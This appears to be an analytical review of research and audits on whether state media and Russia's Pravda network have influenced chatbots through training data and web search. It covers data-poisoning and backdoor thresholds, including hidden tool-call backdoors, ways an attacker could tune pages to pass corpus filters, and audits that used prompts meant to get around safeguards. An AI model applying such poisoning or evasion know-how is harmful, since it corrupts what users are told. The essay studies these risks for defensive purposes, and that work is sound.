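If state media have shaped commercial models, the effect should be strongest in the language those media use. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for other questions.

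The team repeated the test with a language model as the judge and more chatbots. The larger model from each company showed a wider gap:

| Company | Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 84.0% |

Several of the models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The team also found the gap for China in real questions from ChatGPT conversation logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, so it isn't an artefact of how political scientists phrase questions.

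A language gap has several possible causes. Chinese web text produced without state involvement may be more favourable to China than English text is. A company's post-training may differ between languages, and Bladon and Bent found that a strong national preference can first appear at that stage. A chatbot may also adapt its answer to the views it expects from someone writing in Chinese. The experiment with Llama makes it more plausible that state media contributes to the gap, but it can't show how much of the gap in GPT-4o comes from state media.

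For comparison, the team tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer is subject to Chinese regulation. Its answers in Chinese and English were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 percent of the questions. Control over the developer seems to slant a model's answers far more consistently than text on the web does.

The last study covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its official language. The team asked four commercial models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English. Where the press is less free, answers in the official language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press is freest, the answers differed little, or those in the official language were slightly more critical.

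The theory predicts this pattern, and it also appeared when the researchers used Spanish rather than English as the comparison. It did not appear when they asked about the United States and China instead, so a general tendency for some languages to produce friendlier answers doesn't explain it. But press freedom correlates with many other factors, such as national wealth and the amount of text available in a language. The 37 countries also don't include Russia, so the study offers only indirect evidence about Russian media.

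Waight and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced. They report that the results on memorised phrases, Chinese and English answers, and the 37 countries held up when they repeated those studies with the newest models available at publication, and they present the newer results on a companion website. These replications show that the pattern has lasted, but they don't make its cause any clearer.

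The researchers acknowledge that no single study in the set proves the claim in the paper's title. They argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any rival explanation. This conclusion is reasonable for China, where they traced text from government scripts to a public corpus and then changed a model's answers with it. It is less secure for the other countries, for which they have evidence only for the last step.

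### A media system and a covert network

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Governments shaped their media to influence people, and companies then trained models on that media. A chatbot can come to favour a government without anyone intending it, so a favourable answer is weak evidence that a campaign to influence chatbots exists, let alone that it worked.

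For their October 2026 dataset, Li and colleagues searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for the domains of state media outlets. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or 58 million after removing those that appear in more than one crawl. The outlets range from the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent, to government-controlled outlets such as RT.

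After FineWeb's filtering, Russian state outlets still had 8.26 million pages in English and 6.22 million in other languages. The total is roughly equal to the number of articles the Pravda network has published, but the network's articles were counted before any filtering.

Counting by domain probably understates the reach of state media. By this method, state outlets supply only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages, while Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX by their wording. Of those matching documents, 12 percent came from known government and news domains, which is also 0.2 percent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The two domain-based figures agree surprisingly well, given that the corpora and the lists of outlets differ.

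Waight and colleagues point out that a state can both flood the web with its own articles and censor critical ones. Flooding raises *k* in the fraction *k*/(*k* + *m*) and censorship lowers *m*, while a covert network on its own can only raise *k*.

Independent outlets sometimes lower *m* themselves by blocking crawlers. Among English pages from state media in FineWeb, the share from government-controlled outlets, as opposed to independent ones, rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the steep rise since late 2024 to publishers starting to block crawlers, which independent outlets did much more often than controlled ones. Over the same years, the two kinds of state media together fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14 to 0.18 percent of the total, while independent ones shrank from about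 0.22 to 0.01 percent.

Part of this change comes from reclassification. The team applied the 2025 classifications to every year, and the agency that runs Voice of America had just been reclassified from independent to controlled. Under the 2022 classifications, the share of controlled outlets still rose from 33 to 82 percent. The figures also leave out privately owned newspapers, which supply much of the competing text in English.

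The imbalance can be much larger on a particular subject. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from Russian state outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, 95 to 99 percent of the factual statements they extracted came from the Russian side. The numbers were much closer in the two countries' own languages. Models also learn about Crimea from many other sources, but the state media coverage that English readers and crawlers find is mostly Russian.

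State media can also affect a model's answers through retrieval, without the model being trained on it. In a test on 251 disputed territories, Li and colleagues had four models search state media before answering. The models' agreement with Wikipedia about who controls a territory fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, they found signs that public health agencies, and not just propaganda ministries, influence models' answers.

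The Pravda network publishes a great deal and repeats its phrases. But it spreads its output over many languages, and in the larger ones it competes with newspapers, broadcasters and websites that it cannot script or censor.

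## How far the experiments should move the probability that a campaign worked

An experiment in which planted text changes a model proves that data poisoning is possible, but it doesn't show how often real campaigns succeed. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data and chose the behaviour themselves, so their success rate can't be used to estimate a propagandist's. Their result also applies equally to every campaign that has published a few hundred pages, including any that changed nothing, so it doesn't help identify which campaigns worked.

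Bayes' rule separates general knowledge about poisoning from evidence about one campaign. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. Statisticians call the starting probability the prior. The likelihood ratio for a campaign is

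P(evidence | the campaign changed the model) / P(evidence | it did not).

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and propagandists' boasts of success have a ratio close to 1. *LLMs grooming or data voids* points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. An operator would therefore probably make the same boast whether or not any model had changed.

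The poisoning experiments mostly affect the prior probability that a campaign worked, because they concern models in general. Audits of chatbots' answers affect the likelihood ratio, because they are evidence about a particular case.

### A prior built from the four premises

The argument from the experiments to a real campaign depends on all four premises in the table below. If each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises, the probability that all four hold is the product of the four probabilities. The table compares two imaginary readers, and all its values are invented only to show how the calculation works.

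| Premise | Cautious reader | Confident reader |
|---|---|---|
| The text entered the corpus | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| There was enough of it | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The backdoor threshold covers narratives | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| The effect survived post-training | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four | about 0.05 | about 0.66 |

The confident reader's result is almost 15 times the cautious reader's. The second and fourth premises each contribute a factor of 1.8 to that gap, and the third contributes 4.5, more than the other two combined. If the cautious reader changed only the third value to 0.9, the result would rise from about 5 to 20 percent. Changing only the second or only the fourth would raise it to 8 percent. Counting more archived pages can't settle most of this disagreement, because page counts are evidence for only the first two premises.

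The evidence gives little support for a value as high as 0.9, because the threshold varies even between backdoors. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden tool calls (commands an AI agent sends to other software) in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. As in pretraining, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90 percent, however little clean data diluted them, and success became common only from about 1,000. These fine-tuning figures can't be carried over to pretraining, but they are a reason not to apply one behaviour's threshold to another.

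The product in the table is the probability that the whole argument holds, which is somewhat lower than the probability that the campaign worked. A narrative might need more text than a backdoor and still have received enough. Let *a* be the probability that the backdoor threshold covers narratives. Suppose, again for illustration, that the campaign had a 50 percent chance of exceeding that threshold, but only a 5 percent chance of having planted enough text if narratives follow some other rule. With the cautious reader's values for the first and fourth premises,

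P(worked) = 0.9 × [*a* × 0.5 + (1 − *a*) × 0.05] × 0.5.

In this example, someone who has never heard of the 250-document result can set *a* to zero, which gives about 2 percent. A reader who doubts that the result applies to narratives might set *a* to 0.2, which triples the probability to 6 percent. A reader who is nearly certain that it applies might set *a* to 0.9, which gives 20 percent. Even that reader should still think the campaign probably failed, because the dose and the survival of the effect remain uncertain.

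The probability also depends on whether "worked" means changing a model's answer on a particular claim or on at least one of many. Sadeghi and Blachez counted 207 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Suppose each had the cautious reader's 5 percent chance of changing a given model's answer. The chance that at least one did is higher, but how much higher depends on which premises the claims share. If the first and third premises hold or fail for all the claims together, that chance can't exceed 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. If the third premise can hold for some claims and fail for others, as it should if obscure claims behave more like triggers than famous ones do, the limit is 90 percent. It could therefore be quite likely that the network changed at least one answer, and still unlikely that it changed the answer on any particular claim.

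### Where the laboratory flatters a campaign

A real campaign needs crawlers to collect its text and filters to keep it, a step that most experimenters skip. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment on a random page has a 0.13 percent chance of getting through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that text from published poisoning attacks passes the filters about as often as comparable clean text, so a campaign loses pages mainly for the same reasons as any other publisher.

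Experimenters also write text to suit the test. Hu and colleagues wanted to teach their backdoor as a general rule, so they had a language model write documents on 500 topics in each of 20 technical fields, in 50 styles that ranged from forum answers to software manuals. The same association appeared in thousands of different settings. Pravda's operators, by contrast, only repost what other people wrote for human readers.

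The choice of behaviour also affects the threshold an experiment reports. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish largely for convenience. Zhang and colleagues tested only their most potent attack when they looked for the smallest dose that worked, because training runs are expensive. Both choices are sensible on a limited budget, but the resulting thresholds, which are the ones people quote, are the lowest in the literature.

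### Where a campaign has advantages the laboratory lacks

An experiment is usually one training run, but a campaign can publish for years and try again with each new crawl and model.

The pretraining experiments on preferences used English text, but a campaign can choose its language. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with little text on the web may be easier to saturate, putting developers of non-English models at particular risk. Nobody has tested this by planting a narrative in one of these languages and pretraining a model from scratch.

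Commercial models are also far larger than those in the experiments, and larger models tend to learn from fewer examples. But planted brand preferences faded more during fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' larger models, so it is unclear whether a larger model helps a campaign that spreads narratives.

Real attackers can also adapt. Developers of open models publish their sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can run a page through the same filters before posting it. Rewriting comments helped little in Graf and colleagues' tests, but a website owner controls the whole page and could gain more from rewriting it.

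These advantages matter most for an invented event in a language with little coverage, where the laboratory results could understate the campaign's chances. On a famous subject, journalists and encyclopedia editors can publish competing text during the years the campaign spends repeating its claim.

### Pravda before and after November 2024

According to DFRLab, Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English site in November 2024. Even if every page had passed every filter, that is fewer than the 100 documents that failed to implant a simple backdoor. The second premise therefore almost certainly fails for an English model built from Common Crawl data of that date, even if we generously assume that narratives are as easy to plant as gibberish.

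A year later the archive held about 40,000 pages. A very rough estimate, based on three public filtering pipelines, is that between 280 and 22,000 would survive filtering, before duplicates are removed across the whole crawl. All these figures exceed 250, but they count pages on every subject, whereas the experiment's 250 documents all taught the same behaviour. If every archived page repeated one of the 207 false claims, and the pages were spread evenly among them, each claim would have about 193 pages in the archive and between 1 and 106 after filtering.

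The real distribution is surely uneven, so a few claims may have had far more pages than the average. But many pages carry none of the 207 claims, and the network has probably added new claims since March 2025, both of which lower the average. All the pages could, however, contribute to a general slant in favour of Russia, though that slant has to compete with everything else in the corpus about Russia and the war.

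The archive figures also miss several routes into a model:

- **Other languages.** DFRLab's count is for English. Of the roughly 150 sites that Sadeghi and Blachez describe, about 40 publish in Russian under the names of Ukrainian cities and regions, and about 70 are aimed at Europe in languages that include French, Czech, Finnish and Irish.
- **Other English addresses.** The count appears to cover one domain. Sadeghi and Blachez mention a second English-language site in the network at a different address.
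- **Developers' own crawlers.** Graf and colleagues caution that the large companies' crawlers may differ from Common Crawl's in what they visit and how often. Outsiders can't check this.
- **Copied text.** Besides the links in Wikipedia, DFRLab found links to the network in Community Notes, the corrections that users of X attach to posts. No count of Pravda pages includes text that restates a linked claim.

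The next table gives rough priors for one claim in one English model whose developer, unlike Bergmanis and colleagues, does not block the network. It combines the second and third premises into the question of whether there was enough text to shift the model's answers. The values are again illustrative judgements.

| Case | Text with the claim entered | Enough to shift answers | Survived | Product |
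|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim, data ending November 2024 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.15% |
| Much-discussed claim, data ending November 2025 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Invented event that only the network reported, data ending November 2025 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4% |

In the last row, the text is less likely to have entered the corpus because few pages would mention the event. The other two values are higher because there is less competing text and less correction for an obscure claim. Other people could reasonably choose values several times higher or lower. The obscure claim's advantage over the famous one is more certain than any single figure, because the studies of fact learning and of later training both support it.

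### NewsGuard's audit of March 2025

Sadeghi and Blachez published NewsGuard's audit on March 6, 2025, and it did much to spread the accusation. They tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims the network had carried. For each claim, one prompt asked a neutral question, a second assumed the claim was true and asked for details, and a third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards.

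Of the 450 answers, 33.55 percent (151) repeated the false claim, 48.22 percent refuted it, and the rest did neither. An answer counted as repeating the claim even if it also advised caution.

Two thirds of the prompts pushed the chatbot towards the false claim, so the 33 percent is not the rate ordinary users would see. The 150 malicious prompts could in principle account for nearly all the failures. The published results do not break down failures by type of prompt or by chatbot.

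Some of the evidence points clearly to web search. Sadeghi and Blachez report that 56 answers linked to Pravda stories. When they asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four chatbots said yes and cited the network. One named an article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before the audit came out, so it must have found the article by searching.

That leaves at least 95 answers that repeated a claim without linking to Pravda. Training could have contributed to some of them, but so could search results that the chatbot did not cite, other websites with the same story, or compliance with a malicious prompt. Companies also usually stop collecting pretraining data months before they release a model, so most of the chatbots in the audit would have used data from a time when Common Crawl held only a few dozen of the network's English pages.

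### Why a repeated claim says little about training

The likelihood ratio shows how little such an answer reveals. Suppose that search results and the wording of the prompt would make an unaffected chatbot repeat a claim 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that training on the campaign's text would make it repeat the claim in 3 percent of the remaining cases. Then

likelihood ratio = (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.03) / 0.30 = 1.07.

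A prior of 4.5 percent rises to 4.8 percent. With search off, an unaffected model might repeat the claim only 1 percent of the time. The same training effect would then give

likelihood ratio = (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03) / 0.01 ≈ 4,

and the prior of 4.5 percent would rise to 16 percent. For a claim that first appeared after the model's training data ended, the ratio is exactly 1.

With enough answers, an auditor could distinguish a rate of 30 percent from one of 32 percent. But to attribute the difference to a campaign, the auditor would also have to know that the chatbot's rate would have been 30 percent without the campaign, and nobody knows that.

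Testing a model with search turned off helps only if a model unaffected by the campaign would rarely make the claim. Many Pravda stories first appeared in Russian state media, so a model might have learned them there. That possibility moves the likelihood ratio for the Pravda network's influence back towards 1, although the answer may still be good evidence that some form of propaganda shaped the model.

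### The Harvard Misinformation Review audit

The second well-known audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2025, had a much more reassuring result. On April 22, 2025, its four authors gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed very specific Pravda stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked.

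Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. In another count, 34 answers linked to Pravda, almost all of them from Copilot. Four of these used the links to support the claim. Most of the others called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports".

The authors attribute the links to data voids, subjects that reliable outlets have hardly covered. All 34 links appeared in responses to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones, and none in responses to the three prompts on widely debunked claims. They argue that if the network had groomed the models, the links should have appeared across all types of prompt.

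This is good evidence about search but weaker evidence about training. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Additional methodological details appendix for “LLMs grooming or data voids?”* that every chatbot could search the web and controlled when it did so. Their audit, like NewsGuard's, therefore did not separate the effects of search from those of training. The prediction is also a questionable test, because poisoned training data should have the most influence on obscure subjects too, so the observed pattern fits both explanations.

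The low overall rate is more useful because it limits the effect of every possible cause of false answers at once. In April 2025, training and search together did not make these chatbots support the tested claims very often. This lowers the probability that a campaign had a large effect on what users see, particularly on well-known claims. It doesn't rule out a small effect, or a change in the model that good search results hid.

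The 416 answers also provide less evidence than 416 independent ones would. They came from trying 52 combinations of prompt and chatbot eight times each, and most chatbots gave the same kind of answer nearly every time. The authors call the audit preliminary.

They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, using obscure ones designed to evade safeguards, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Differences in prompts and scoring probably explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 percent, though neither audit shows how much.

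### Audits from 2026

Newer audits have produced both higher and lower rates, and they too mostly measure search. *Дослідження* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports on a study in which the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models. The study tested claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda group that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. About one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, another 31 percent used them without naming their source, and 52 percent refuted them. Demos highlighted false material placed on respectable-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search.

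The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rate of models repeating contested claims. The Index built its questions from subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore. With web search available, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested claim in 70 percent of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent of its 128. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true in 48 percent and Claude in 28 percent. When asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim from July 2026, Mistral gave answers ranging from finding no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

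| Audit | Answers | Questions | Supported or repeated the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 450 | False claims, with many leading or malicious prompts | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids*, April 2025 | 416 | A mixture of obscure and widely debunked claims | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | 3,000 | Claims from one Russian propaganda group | About 17% |
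| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70–71% |

The audits used different questions and scoring methods, so these rates don't form a trend. An auditor can get a high rate by asking only about data voids, and can lower it by including famous falsehoods.

GDI also ran a small test that comes closer to separating the causes. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from search, which reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), and GDI considers the sample too small to show a difference. The remaining agreement didn't necessarily come from training, because a model can't have learned a claim that is newer than its training data, and the same story may have been on sites that weren't on the list.

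Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues examined a much larger set of 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 percent of answers in Russian, 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. In a comparison with the Swedish election, the figure for Russian was 20.9 percent. Exposure to these sources did not rise as the Latvian vote approached, which is one reason they attribute the exposure to retrieval and not a coordinated operation.

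They also found these sources most often on well-documented topics, a pattern that data voids can't explain. The sources were mainly overt Russian state media and institutions, and the answers were generally factual. So a chatbot may rely on state sources even when others exist, and its answer may still be accurate.

Researchers can study open models' answers without the influence of a company's search engine. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested four open models built on the same base model and trained further for different language communities. The prompts covered ten wartime narratives, such as denials of the killings at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Since the models share a base, the differences must come from later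 training. An auditor who saw only the Ukrainian model's answers could easily have mistaken the effect of that training for the effect of a propaganda campaign.

The growth of the network's archive offers a better test. An auditor could take two models from the same developer, one with data ending before November 2024 and one with data ending a year or more later, and turn search off. The auditor would ask about claims the network had carried and equally obscure claims it had ignored. The estimated effect would be

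(later rate − earlier rate for the network's claims) − (later rate − earlier rate for the other claims).

The subtraction removes changes that affect both sets of claims, such as a new style of post-training. It would not remove the influence of RT or other sources that carried the same stories, so the test would work best with claims that spread mainly through the network.

### Marker documents

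Developers could measure the missing quantities directly. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors, or "canaries", in their own large training runs at several doses and check which ones still work after post-training. They credit the suggestion to Google's technical report on its PaLM 2 model and a 2024 survey of open problems in AI safety. The results would reflect a full-sized corpus and a company's real post-training, which outsiders can't reproduce. Researchers could also use the canaries to test methods of detecting backdoors.

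Harmless backdoors would provide evidence on dose and survival, but not on whether narratives follow the same rule. To test that, a developer would have to plant harmless claims, such as invented details about villages that don't exist. It could write 2,000 claims, choose 1,000 at random, and put each chosen claim into a fixed number of documents. After post-training, it would ask the model about all 2,000 with search turned off.

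The claims left out would show how often the model gives the intended answer by chance, so the developer would not need to train a second model for comparison. Suppose the model gave that answer for 5 percent of the claims left out and 8 percent of the planted ones. The standard error of the difference would be

√(0.05 × 0.95/1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/1,000) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points, so a shift of 3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Planting different claims in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents would show how the effect grows with the dose. Adding documents that contradict some of the claims would show how much competing text weakens it.

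Inserting documents straight into a corpus would still not show how often they would survive crawling and filtering. To measure that, someone would have to publish markers on ordinary websites and search the finished corpus for them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that Common Crawl captured 53 Nepenthes pages in 2025 and that one of them reached FineWeb, which was an accidental test of this kind.

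Developers have some reason to hesitate before planting markers. Invented claims make a product slightly less accurate, and if a company published its list of markers, later crawls would collect the list and spoil the test for future models. A company is also unlikely to plant falsehoods about a real war in a chatbot that millions of people use, so markers would measure a campaign's effect on obscure subjects much better than its effect on the contested subjects that most of the accusations concern.
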